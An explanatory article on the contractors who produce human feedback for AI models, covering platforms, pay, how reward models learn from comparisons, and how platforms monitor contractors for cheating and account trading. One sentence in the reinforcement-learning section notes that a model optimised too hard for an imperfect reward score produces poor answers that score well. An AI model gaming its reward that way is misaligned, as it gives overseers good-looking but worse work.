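# Cheating, monitoring and leaks among the contractors who train and evaluate AI models

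## Who produces human feedback for AI models, and how it is used

Human feedback data consists of the answers, ratings and marking schemes that people produce so that developers can train and test AI models. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing, without human grading. After this stage it writes fluently but is unreliable as an assistant. Developers then use human feedback to teach it which answers people want, and later to measure whether the training worked.

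Developers mostly buy this work from platforms, companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor that recruit contractors and sell the results to the developer, called the client. Contractors are usually self-employed and work at home. Some outline objects in photographs for a few cents per task, while others are lawyers or doctors earning professional rates. The client is paying for a person's own judgement, but neither the client nor the platform is there to see whether a person supplied it. A contractor could paste the task into a chatbot, rent out their account, or talk about a secret project online. Platforms watch for all of this, but people disagree about how closely they should watch.

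### One task, from client to contractor and back

This example is invented, but its steps match how platforms ran such projects in 2025 and 2026. An AI developer notices that its model gives poor advice about rented housing. It orders two thousand tasks on the subject from a platform, which opens a project codenamed "Lantern" and advertises for housing lawyers. Dana, who practised for nine years and is between jobs, sits a video interview with an AI interviewer, passes a background check and signs a contract. She then installs time-tracking software and joins a chat channel with several hundred strangers, still without being told who the client is.

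Dana's job is to write a question that a tenant might really ask and that the client's model gets wrong. The model answers her first two attempts well, so she can't use them. Her third is about a tenant whose building changed owners mid-lease and whose deposit went missing between the old owner and the new one. The model answers confidently but doesn't mention the deposit. Dana then writes a rubric, a dozen-line list of criteria for scoring any answer to that question. For example, the answer should say who may owe the tenant the money, tell the tenant which papers to collect, and cite no made-up laws. She also writes a reference answer that would earn full marks. The task takes her three hours.

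A reviewer, who is also a contractor, objects to the ninth criterion, "gives helpful advice", because two graders could read it differently. Dana changes it to "names at least one source of free legal help". The reviewer approves the task and the platform delivers it in a batch. The project then stops while the client trains on the batch and checks whether its model has improved. When the client returns, it wants tasks about commercial leases instead, which leaves Dana without work.

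*Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces a real invitation to do much the same work. The email invited Horgan, as a science journalist, to join a Mercor network whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade model output.

### The kinds of work

*Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 3 models, which lists three tasks for data workers: choosing preferred outputs, evaluating outputs against criteria, and adversarial testing.

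| Kind of work | What the contractor does | Where the client uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes the answer the model should have given | Early fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the answer |
| Preference comparison | Picks the better of two answers, or ranks several | Training a reward model, which predicts what people prefer |
| Rubric | Writes the criteria for a good answer | Scoring answers, in training or in tests |
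| Adversarial testing | Tries to make the model fail or misbehave | Finding weaknesses, which may then become training material |
| Benchmark question | Writes a problem together with its answer or marking scheme | Comparing models with one another |
| Evaluation rating | Scores answers on a scale | Deciding whether a new version is better than the old one |

OpenAI described demonstrations and comparisons in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers in the demonstration dataset, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The comparison dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

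Rubrics became important later, as developers turned to professional work. A computer can check whether code runs, so models could improve at programming by trial and error. No such check exists for a legal memo or a marketing plan, and a rubric is an attempt to build one. According to the summary of *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's chief executive, AI labs need rubrics more than raw text. Foody has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells rubrics, but the job advertisements also support it. Mercor also uses its contractors' tasks and rubrics in Apex, a public benchmark that, according to Fortune (2026), grades models in medicine, law, management consulting and investment banking. Surge AI produced an older, simpler test for OpenAI called GSM8K, a set of 8,500 maths problems.

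Ratings depend heavily on who gives them, even when raters have a rubric. Anthropic asked specialists to try to develop catastrophic chemical or biological scenarios with help from Claude Mythos 5.1, for the system card (safety document) that accompanied the model in September 2026. They rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Most rating is far more ordinary. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes it as editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

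### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, a score. Nobody tells it what the number should be. Its only evidence is a pile of pairs in which a contractor preferred one answer to the other. OpenAI's version converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(contractor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

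Equal scores give 50%. A one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs. When the model scores A one point above B, the pair adds 0.31 to the total if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B, which leads to a larger correction to the model. The formula depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. OpenAI therefore fixed the scale by setting the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations to zero.

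To save time, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them in as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular pairs and getting worse at judging new ones. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this.

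The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it close to the version that learned from demonstrations, because a model optimised too strongly for an imperfect score will produce poor answers that score well. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. The judgements of about 40 people therefore shaped answers that none of them had read, and the language model could also pick up any habit they shared.

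Any two of the contractors gave the same preference 72.6% of the time, a measure known as inter-annotator agreement. In an earlier project on summarising text, the researchers themselves agreed about 73% of the time. On open-ended questions, two conscientious people will therefore differ on roughly one comparison in four, so a platform that treats disagreement as a sign of carelessness will be wrong fairly often.

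### The platforms

At least 30 companies supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them. The count is based on public information and is probably too low, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused to name their suppliers in 2025.

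Open marketplaces let almost anyone register and pick up small tasks. Amazon launched the best known, Mechanical Turk, in 2005 and has advertised a workforce of more than 500,000. Clickworker and Microworkers work similarly. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that most data workers come in through such sites, as independent "work providers".

Expert networks select people for their expertise. Mercor, founded in 2023, says that around 30,000 professionals work on its projects each week; investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. Scale AI recruits specialists through a subsidiary called Outlier and claims more than 700,000 contributors with degrees. Surge AI took in over $1 billion in 2024, and its founder, Edwin Chen, put its contractors at more than a million in 2025, according to AI Engineer. The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* lists 110 employees that year. A weekly headcount isn't comparable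 to a total that may include everyone who has ever worked for a company, so these figures are little help in judging which platform is largest.

Outsourcing firms such as TELUS Digital, Sama and GlobalLogic take on whole projects and supply the workers and managers. Their workers are more often employees. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas) reports that when GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people who had been helping to train Google's Gemini, Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for the workers' conditions.

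The categories overlap. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing firm, but *Data Work in Egypt* lists it as a microtask site, and Scale AI has run both Outlier and Remotasks, which it used for cheap general labelling.

All of these suppliers depend on a few very large buyers. Silva found single clients that accounted for between 14% and 48% of a supplier's revenue. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. Weinberg and Hornstein reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor also relies heavily on the developers of large AI models. A platform that depends on so few clients could lose a large part of its business over one bad batch or one leak, which partly explains how it treats contractors.

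### Pay, contracts and secrecy

Platforms pay for small tasks by the piece. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms, told Rojas that she earned between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Specialist work is more often paid by the hour. Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, Malay speakers and people who can code in Spanish, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found rates of $150 and above at the top of the market. Fortune reported that some Mercor contractors work ten hours a week and others forty or more.

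Pay depends on location as much as on skill. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* compared American annotators earning $10 to $25 an hour with Kenyans earning as little as $2 for the same type of work. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its suppliers to pay at least $16 an hour, and Scale AI says its rates match or exceed local minimum wages.

Nearly everyone on the marketplaces and expert networks is an independent contractor. In its reply to Silva, Scale AI described its contractors as people "who choose when and how much they work". As independent contractors, they also get no paid leave, overtime pay or notice. A platform can deactivate contractors, removing them from a project or from the entire platform, sometimes without a reason. Contractors have sued Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, arguing that they were really employees.

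Confidentiality agreements cover almost all of this work. Typically, contractors may not name the client, even if they guess it, and may describe the job only in vague terms. Fuentes could not tell Rojas which company had failed to pay her around $900, because she had signed such an agreement. Privacy International noted that Kenyan workers on Remotasks knew their projects by names like "Crab Generation" and did not know that Scale AI owned the site. Surge AI recruits under other brands, including Data Annotation and Task Up. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023) identifies the company behind the site as Smart Ecosystem, Inc.

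Clients have reason to keep their projects secret, because a set of tasks shows where a model is weak and what its developer plans to fix. After Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of Scale AI, Google cut its ties with the company, reportedly to keep its priorities and data out of Meta's reach. By one account, Google's contract was worth about $150 million a year to Scale AI. The secrecy also makes it hard for contractors to prove their experience to the next platform or compare terms with colleagues.

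Platforms also forbid contractors to pass off a chatbot's answers, ratings or rubrics as their own. The platforms sell verified human expertise, and a client that wanted chatbot text could generate it itself. Contractors can still use AI when a task requires it, since many tasks consist of a conversation with the client's model.

### Quality control before 2022

Worries about the quality of paid online labelling are much older than chatbots. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a 2008 paper on non-expert labels for language tasks, titled *Cheap and fast—but is it good?* Buyers on the early marketplaces used a few standard methods to control quality. They admitted only workers who had a good record or had passed a qualifying test. They gave the same item to several people and took the majority answer, which works as long as the mistakes are independent. They also mixed in gold tasks,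 items whose answer the buyer already knew, and dropped workers who got too many wrong.

By 2022 the leading developers disagreed about how much screening and supervision their contractors needed. OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test and kept in close touch with them through a shared chat room. Anthropic recruited mainly from Mechanical Turk's most prolific "master" workers in the United States and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it hoped varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Neither company compared the two methods directly, but OpenAI did hire a second group without the screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened group.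 This is some evidence against the assumption that screening raises agreement, though agreement does not show that the workers' judgments were correct.

The older checks are still used for work that consists of ratings and choices. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, reports that annotators could start only once their ratings matched those of experts closely enough. Dana's rubric is harder to check this way. Ten housing lawyers would write ten different rubrics, several of them good, so there is no majority to count and no single answer to plant as a gold task. A platform can pay a second expert to read the work, which is slow and expensive, or it can watch how the contractor produces it.

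## How platforms monitor contractors

Monitoring begins before the first paid task. A 2026 feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine follows a contractor named Katya through much the same steps as Dana. In its opening, which appears in AInauten's *You Could Be Next*, Katya clicked on a job advertisement and reached a Mercor page with instructions to interview on camera with an AI named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab, but a few weeks later, still out of work, she applied.

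An on-camera interview tests whether applicants can talk about the field they claim to know, and it gives the platform a recording of their faces and voices. Scale AI's September 2025 privacy policy for Outlier and its other contractor sites allows it to analyse images and recordings of contractors to check their skills or measure their faces. Mercor evidently kept such material, since The Sunday Draft, a newsletter, lists video interviews, voice recordings and facial biometrics among the data exposed when hackers attacked the company in 2026.

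Most projects then have their own instructions to study and a qualifying test to pass. This filters out people who can't follow the client's rules, and it costs the platform little if it doesn't pay for the time. A class action in California accuses Surge AI of making contractors complete copious unpaid training and testing before they can start on a project. Dzieza reported the claim in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* and added that he had found the same problem throughout the industry two years earlier. Applicants who take a test unsupervised at home can also give the questions to a chatbot. Cheating in a live interview is harder, but still possible.

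### Identity, location and device

Outlier uses the verification company Persona to check contractors' identities. Contractors submit a photo of a passport or other government ID, along with a selfie or short video of their face. Persona checks whether the document is authentic and whether the faces match. In its policy, Persona tells LinkedIn users that it may also compare their details with outside data sources, and that LinkedIn decides what to do with the result. If Scale has the same arrangement, Persona reports a mismatch to Scale, which decides whether the contractor keeps working.

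Scale can repeat the check "at regular intervals" after sign-up and keep the face data for up to two years after the contractor last used the service. It may also tell clients that it has confirmed a person's identity. Scale says contractors can verify themselves another way "under certain circumstances". It now checks more than it did in mid-2024, or at least discloses more. In the July 2024 version of its policy, Outlier asked for proof of identity "in certain instances" and mentioned neither Persona nor facial measurements.

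Repeating the identity check makes sense because a single check can't stop people from trading accounts. The seller signs up with real documents, passes, and hands over the password. After that, only a new selfie will reveal that a different person is working, and even this fails if the seller stays available to take it. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter posed as a buyer and found European Outlier accounts for sale in WhatsApp groups. One seller included a proxy, which makes the buyer's internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

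The proxy is meant to defeat the simplest location check, in which the platform compares the approximate location of the contractor's IP address with the country on the account. Platforms therefore collect other information too. Outlier records the browser, the operating system and device identifiers, and it receives a country of residence from Google or Facebook if the contractor logs in through them. Invisible Technologies, which recruits contractors through a site called Meridial, also collects a list of installed plugins and checks for prohibited automation software. A platform could use this information to notice that one laptop was running five accounts, or that an account had moved from Vienna to Manila overnight. Neither company's policy explains which combinations lead to a flag, presumably because sellers could use the explanation to avoid detection.

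Researchers at Northeastern University examined nine workplace-monitoring platforms and found that three had phone apps that could collect a worker's location at any time, even in the background. These were general workplace tools, and most AI training and evaluation work is done on a computer, so the finding doesn't show that contractors are usually tracked this way.

### Checks on the finished work

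The oldest way for a platform to check the work contractors submit is to use gold tasks, the hidden items with known answers, but these can misjudge people. If a platform plants ten and requires eight correct answers, a careful contractor who gets 90% of such items right will still fail about 7% of the time, while someone who gets only half right will pass about 5% of the time. With twenty gold tasks and a pass mark of sixteen, those figures fall to about 4% and 0.6%, but the platform has to pay for twenty answers it already has.

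For essays, rubrics and other open-ended work, platforms rely on reviewers like the one who objected to Dana's ninth criterion, and a second reviewer may check a sample of the first one's decisions. Invisible lets contractors who review others' work see the submissions but not the screen recordings. A reviewer who suspects that a chatbot wrote an answer can therefore judge only from the text, and can at most report the suspicion to someone with more access.

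An AI-text detector automates this judgement by estimating how likely it is that a language model wrote a finished text. Some detectors measure how predictable each word would be to a language model, since models favour likely words. Others are trained on large collections of human and machine writing. Detectors are cheap and need no software on the contractor's computer, but they may also flag honest writers whose style is plain and regular. Rubrics are hard for them to judge, because a good rubric is a short list of flat, similar sentences. Neither Scale nor Invisible names an AI-text detector in its privacy policy, although both reserve the right to analyse contractors' activity for fraud.

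Time limits do more to control platforms' costs than to prevent cheating. According to IrpiMedia's Italian investigation *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and watched", 2026), contractors on Outlier told researchers that they usually had around twenty minutes for a task and that the platform halved their pay if they overran. Outlier shows each batch of tasks to several contractors at once, and the first to click on a task gets it. They are not paid while they wait for the next batch. A former contractor, whom IrpiMedia calls Clara, said she rushed from one task to the next because others would take the work if she was slow. Task times can also reveal cheating, since a person who writes a detailed answer in two minutes has probably had help.

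### Watching the screen

These checks don't show how the contractor produced the answer, but time-tracking software shows part of it. Mercor uses a program called Insightful, according to Ben's Bites' *How AI training company Mercor, valued at $10B in 2025*, which summarises Dzieza's feature and describes the software as invasive. The Sunday Draft reports that the attack on Mercor exposed screenshots taken silently and at random from contractors' computers. Dzieza also wrote, in a passage reprinted by Longreads, that a contractor's income depends partly on satisfying each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

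Such metrics often include an activity score, the share of a period in which the software registered the keyboard or mouse. If Dana types, clicks or scrolls during 240 of the 600 seconds in a ten-minute period, she scores 40%. The score can catch a contractor who bills for an afternoon away from the desk, but it is a poor measure of thinking. If Dana then spends ten minutes reading a lease, which is the part of the job that needs a lawyer, her score drops close to zero. Someone who pastes chatbot answers and jiggles the mouse would score higher.

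Outlier contractors have had to use a similar program, Hubstaff. A source at Scale AI told The Guardian that it served to pay people accurately and not to "actively monitor" them (*Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, 2026). But a program that takes screenshots to verify someone's hours creates the same record whether or not a manager watches live. AI developers sometimes impose this software directly. In 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told the tutors who write and rate material for its models to install Hubstaff on their computers.

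By August 2026 Outlier also had its own screen-monitoring tool. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the notice about the tool that Scale gives contractors. On monitored projects the tool takes an image of the screen about once a minute, or around 180 images for a task as long as Dana's, and in some circumstances it records video. Contractors have to switch it on themselves and may refuse. Those who refuse can't start or continue a paid session on that project, but they keep their account and can work on projects without monitoring.

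Invisible's March 2026 policy allows the company to record a contractor's full screen and use their camera. Camera use is compulsory on some tasks. An indicator shows when screen recording is on.

| | Outlier's screen-monitoring tool | Invisible's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | An image about once a minute, sometimes video | Recording of everything visible |
| Camera | None | Facial geometry, eye tracking and presence detection |
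| Keyboard and mouse | Only what appears on the screen | Rates of activity |
| Normal deletion | Images after 7 days, video after 90 | Screen recordings and camera data after 14 days |
| Longer storage | Images selected for an investigation | Material relevant to an investigation or dispute |
| Decision after a flag | Software can trigger suspension or withheld pay | A person can review fraud flags and terminations |

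A screen recording can reveal a chatbot in another window, a stranger operating the computer remotely, or a confidential task being copied into a private document, but not a phone lying next to the keyboard. Eye tracking can help detect phone use, because someone who copies from a phone keeps looking away from the screen. However, so does a lawyer or chemist who has good reason to consult a textbook.

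Recording also captures much that is unrelated to the work. Contractors mostly use their own computers, and Scale warns them that its images may include other tabs, notifications, personal content and information about third parties. If a friend's message is on screen when an image is taken, Scale stores it, even though the friend may never have heard of Outlier.

Invisible's policy is inconsistent about who can see its recordings. One section restricts access to designated quality and compliance staff, but a later section allows clients to receive screen recordings and biometric monitoring data where their agreement requires it.

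### Pastes, keystrokes and session replay

A platform can monitor how contractors write an answer without installing anything, because they work on its web page. Browsers let the page detect each key press, paste and switch to another tab. Typing a 300-word answer at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes and roughly 1,800 keystrokes, while pasting the same answer from a chatbot registers as a single event. A paste that long suggests cheating, but many careful people write in a word processor first, and a cheat can retype a chatbot's answer by hand.

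Session replay takes this idea further by recording enough about a visit to play it back. It usually works as follows:

1. When the page opens, a script saves its structure and text.
2. The script then logs each change with the time at which it happened, such as a letter added to a box, a click, a scroll or a new mouse position.
3. Every few seconds it sends the accumulated changes to a server.
4. To replay the session, another program loads the saved page and applies the changes in order.

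A replay looks like a video of the screen, although no video was recorded. The file is small, and it can include sentences that the contractor wrote and then deleted. It covers only the page that carries the script, so it wouldn't show a chatbot open in the next window, whereas a screenshot would. Web companies mainly use replay to find out where customers get stuck, so its presence on a work platform doesn't prove that anyone is using it to detect cheating.

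### The audit of Outlier

Outsiders rarely see which of these tools a platform runs. The fullest evidence so far comes from *Surveillance at scale*, a report on Outlier published on 15 October 2026 by DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis to support workers and unions. IrpiMedia reports that the researchers interviewed 35 workers, all from European countries. According to Hetzscholdt's *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026), the researchers also analysed browser traffic involving 11 workers and read 94 of the manuals that tell contractors how to do their tasks. ChatGPT-6 wrote that account from the underlying documents, so its details need more caution than the rest.

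The traffic evidence consists of HAR (HTTP Archive) files, which any common browser can make. The user opens the developer tools, works as usual and saves a log of the page's requests, with their times, destinations and often their contents. An analyst can then separate requests to the platform from requests to other companies. The method doesn't require the platform's cooperation, and it captures requests sent after login, which an outsider visiting the public website can't see.

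The published counts differ. IrpiMedia reports 16 monitoring programs, which collected biometric data, social media activity and behaviour on the platform. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), citing Reuters, gives up to 19 trackers. One count may cover distinct programs and the other the highest number that a worker encountered. Ghostery, which makes tracker-blocking software, lists 39 on its *outlier.ai* page, but that total covers everything seen over many visits to the domain. Those visits may include public recruitment pages, where advertising trackers are normal, so the larger number doesn't contradict the audit.

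Some of the trackers have little apparent use in supervising Scale's contractors. Those from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook are advertising tools, which companies typically use to learn which advertisements bring people to a site. According to Popular AI, the complaints allege that trackers linked to these and other companies received IP addresses, identifiers and details of the pages that contractors had open.

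Other tools recorded the work itself. Reuters reported that the trackers logged keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. The trackers probably sent data every few seconds but recorded it more often, since a smooth replay needs finer timing. Ghostery's tally provides some independent support. It lists FullStory, a company known for session replay, at a frequency of 68% across pages on Outlier's domain, and the software-monitoring company Datadog at 45%.

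A HAR file is good evidence that data left a contractor's browser, but it can't show how long the recipient kept the data, whether anyone at Scale watched a replay, or what the contractor had agreed to beforehand. Eleven workers are too few to establish how many of the platform's 900,000 contractors had the same experience. IrpiMedia also reports that contractors' data reached AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, but this finding seems weaker. According to Hetzscholdt, Persona lists both companies as conditional subcontractors, meaning that they process data only for some of its services. The list therefore doesn't prove that either company received a contractor's passport.

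The researchers are not neutral, since noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* names both groups as partners in the five privacy complaints it filed against Scale on 27 October 2026. This gives them a reason to select striking cases, but Scale could check a traffic log against its own records and publish any error. So far it has responded only in general terms. In *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, Rijo (2026) quotes Scale as calling the claims unfounded and inaccurate and saying that it discloses its practices and requires consent. Scale's September 2025 policy discloses cookies, pixel tags and the sharing of personal information with advertising networks, but it doesn't mention keystrokes or session replay.

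### From a flag to deactivation

Platforms can flag contractors for a failed selfie, a suspicious screenshot or a run of wrong answers, and the consequences vary by platform. Popular AI reports that an automated detection on Outlier can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases because of a single image. In *Is Outlier AI a Scam*, DeleteMe interprets the platform's terms as allowing it to delay or withhold pay while it investigates a violation, and to close an account at any time without notice. DeleteMe found no clear way to appeal a refusal to pay.

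Invisible promises more protection. It says it will not base terminations or fraud flags on automated processing alone, and contractors can ask a person to review a decision. This safeguard depends on reviewers being willing to disagree with the software, and Invisible publishes nothing about whether they are. The company may also keep data about banned accounts indefinitely to stop the same person from registering again.

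Deactivation is the most visible penalty, but a platform can also send a contractor less work. IrpiMedia reports that an automated system on Outlier assigns tasks using data on contractors' performance and behaviour. Contractors who stop getting tasks can't easily tell whether this is because of their record or because the client has paused the project. Some have tried to find out by requesting their data from Scale. According to noyb, four of them received no answer.

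### Recordings as training data

Recordings of skilled people at work can be used to train AI models as well as to supervise contractors. AI developers want models that can operate a computer as an office worker does, and such models learn from examples of people doing it. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes a Meta spokesperson making this point and reports that OpenAI has asked contractors, through the data company Handshake AI, to upload real files from their past and current jobs. A platform with thousands of hours of video of lawyers and programmers working might be tempted to sell the recordings as training data, in addition to selling the work itself.

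Scale denies doing this. It told Reuters that it neither sells contributors' personal data nor uses it to train customers' AI models. However, in its September 2025 policy, Scale reserves the right to use information about contractors' activity, including automatically collected data, to "develop, research, and test improvements to our and our Customers' products and services". Many of its customers make AI models. The clause excludes face data from identity checks, which Scale promises not to sell or profit from. The policy neither clearly authorises training on records of work sessions nor rules it out, so contractors have to rely on Scale's statement to Reuters.

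Scale has advertised openly for research footage. In one project, Outlier asked people in the United States to wear or carry a GoPro camera and record 25 hours of their work, hobbies and daily routines. Participants in a project like that know they are being paid for the video. A contractor who turns on a screen recorder to get paid for writing rubrics has not agreed to supply footage for research.

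Invisible's wording is stricter. The company says it collects monitoring data "strictly" for preventing fraud, verifying payment, assuring quality, and enforcing security and its terms, which doesn't include training models. But it reserves the right to strip personal details from contractors' data and use the result for any lawful purpose. Once a client receives a recording, the client's own privacy policy applies, and a contractor who doesn't know the client's name can't read that policy.

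## Three views on monitoring and data quality

Any platform has to check the work it pays for. People disagree about how much of a contractor's screen, face and working day it may record, and about whether recording addresses the causes of bad data. Platforms and some of their clients defend monitoring as a condition of buying skilled work from strangers. Privacy groups, unions and labour researchers answer that it demands too much of contractors, who can't realistically refuse it or contest its results. Others, including some people at the platforms, blame bad data mostly on low pay, time pressure, vague instructions and poor selection, and say screen recording fixes none of these.

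### The platforms' case

Platforms buy work from people their staff never meet. Scale AI's *Product Manager, Trust & Safety*, a job advertisement for a leader of the company's anti-fraud work, mentions more than 500,000 contributors in over 100 countries and calls keeping fraud out "foundational". It lists the threats as "account farming, task manipulation, quality gaming, payment fraud, and collusion". Account farming usually means running many accounts at once, and quality gaming means passing the checks without doing what the client wants.

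Such worries are older than ChatGPT. Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace (MTurk) told its users that it would work in 2020 on identity checks for all its international workers. But chatbots made it easier to fake expertise convincingly. Before chatbots, someone who knew no law had to find a lawyer to help with a legal task or submit an answer that a reviewer would probably reject.

Some breaches also can't be detected from the finished work. If Dana paid a colleague to write her rubric, the rubric might be excellent, but its author would have passed no background check and signed no confidentiality agreement with the client. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* therefore require contractors to complete every task themselves, without other people, bots or outside tools unless the project calls for them. Contractors may not share, buy or sell accounts. Scale AI describes the purpose of one anti-fraud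 team as "safeguarding human authenticity and genuineness in AI training".

Some clients evidently agree. xAI, an AI developer, told its own tutors to install Hubstaff, and Google reportedly left Scale because it feared its secrets would be exposed.

Platforms add that contractors know about the monitoring and accept it. Mercor publishes a list of what it looks for, such as idle time on the clock, undisclosed AI use and second accounts. It says its Insightful software takes a few screenshots an hour, and only while the contractor's timer is running. Mercor tells contractors, "Monitoring exists to protect both you and our clients." Scale gave Reuters similar reasons. According to Popular AI's summary, Scale said its checks guard against fraud, keep clients' material confidential and make payments accurate. On this view, monitoring is an ordinary term in a contract between a business and a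 self-employed professional, who is free to decline it.

There is a serious economic argument that monitoring protects honest contractors. When buyers can't tell good work from bad, they pay less for all of it, and the good sellers leave. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose a genuine rubric is worth $300 to a client, a fake one is worth nothing, and Dana, an honest contractor, won't write one for less than $250. If one rubric in five is fake, an unchecked rubric is worth $240 on average, so the client won't pay what Dana asks. She leaves, the share of fakes goes up, and the price drops again. If monitoring costs $20 a rubric and cuts the fakes to one in fifty, each rubric is worth $274 after that cost, and the client can afford to hire her.

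The result depends on how many rubrics were fake before monitoring. If only one in fifty was fake, unchecked work is worth $294 a rubric, and even perfect monitoring, which costs $20 a rubric, would reduce that to $280.

Mercor makes the argument less formally: "When integrity is verifiable, trusted experts are recognized for their work." Scale AI likewise says that a trustworthy platform benefits "well-intentioned Contributors" as well as customers. Some evidence suggests that workers want checks. TransUnion's *Gig Economy Infographic* reports that 69% of gig earners wanted platforms to check devices at sign-up, and that nearly half had come across fraud or abuse. But TransUnion sells identity checks, and it surveyed gig workers in general. Almost 45% had suffered from "tip-baiting" (a customer promises a tip and then withdraws it), a problem for couriers more than for people who write rubrics.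 A device check at sign-up is also much less intrusive than a screenshot every minute.

A platform can have good reason to look for fraud and still do it badly. In its job advertisement, Scale says that it built its defences in response to particular incidents. It says the new manager will inherit a "patchwork" of tools and must reduce false positives, meaning honest work that the tools wrongly flag.

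### The case against close monitoring

Critics can most easily object to tools that have little to do with cheating. The five complaints that noyb filed against Scale concern web trackers, repeated face checks and unanswered requests for personal data, rather than the company's screen-monitoring tool. Rijo quotes Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a data protection lawyer at noyb, on the trackers: "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

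The reasons Scale gave Reuters don't answer this question, and an advertising tracker may even weaken confidentiality. If the complaints are right, the trackers sent details of the pages that contractors had open on secret projects to outside companies, some of whose owners build AI models.

Screenshots and face checks serve the purposes that platforms give for them, but the objection is that they are disproportionate. A platform that records everyone to catch a minority collects a great deal of information about people who did nothing wrong. Mercor says that Insightful doesn't monitor personal files and applications unless contractors open them while the timer is running. Contractors who work on a home computer therefore have to protect their own privacy. Dana, for example, would have to stop the timer before reading a message from her doctor.

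In noyb's announcement of the complaints, Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociology researcher at DiPLab, says that Europeans would not accept this kind of surveillance in any other job. His claim is probably too strong, because general workplace-monitoring software has plenty of buyers. But an employee can usually take a complaint to a union or an employment tribunal, which is harder for someone who is self-employed on paper. According to noyb, platforms wrongly classify workers as self-employed to get around labour law. The critics find it contradictory that Scale describes its contractors as people who choose when and how much they work, yet wants to see their screens every minute on some projects.

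Traditional employment doesn't guarantee lighter supervision either. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on working conditions, found "excessive surveillance" and "dangerous levels of job strain" at the outsourcing firm Sama. Sama's managers responded by promising improvements. Scale has been less receptive, and told Silva that Fairwork's evaluation of Scale's platform was "overly subjective in key areas".

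The critics also doubt that contractors meaningfully consent to monitoring, because people who need the money will agree to most terms. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those workers, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care. Clara, the former Outlier contractor, told IrpiMedia that she had needed the money to pay her rent and get to the end of the month.

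Scale can reply that a contractor who refuses its screen-monitoring tool loses only the projects that require it. That helps when other work is available, but the contractors DiPLab interviewed could not tell when the next batch of tasks would come. Mercor requires Insightful for its projects, so a contractor who objects to the software has no other projects to choose from on the platform. As Popular AI points out, Scale's notice relies on the company's "legitimate interests", rather than consent, as the legal basis for screen monitoring.

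### Arguing with a flag

A contractor who accepts monitoring may still have trouble challenging decisions based on it. Mercor reviews all time logs every week and can deduct hours when screenshots show no activity or an unrelated task, or when it finds AI use on a task that prohibits it. It can also reduce or reverse payment, remove people from projects and suspend their access to the platform. Some of these decisions are simple, but others depend on how a reviewer interprets a screenshot, and screenshots, like activity scores, can make a contractor who is reading look idle.

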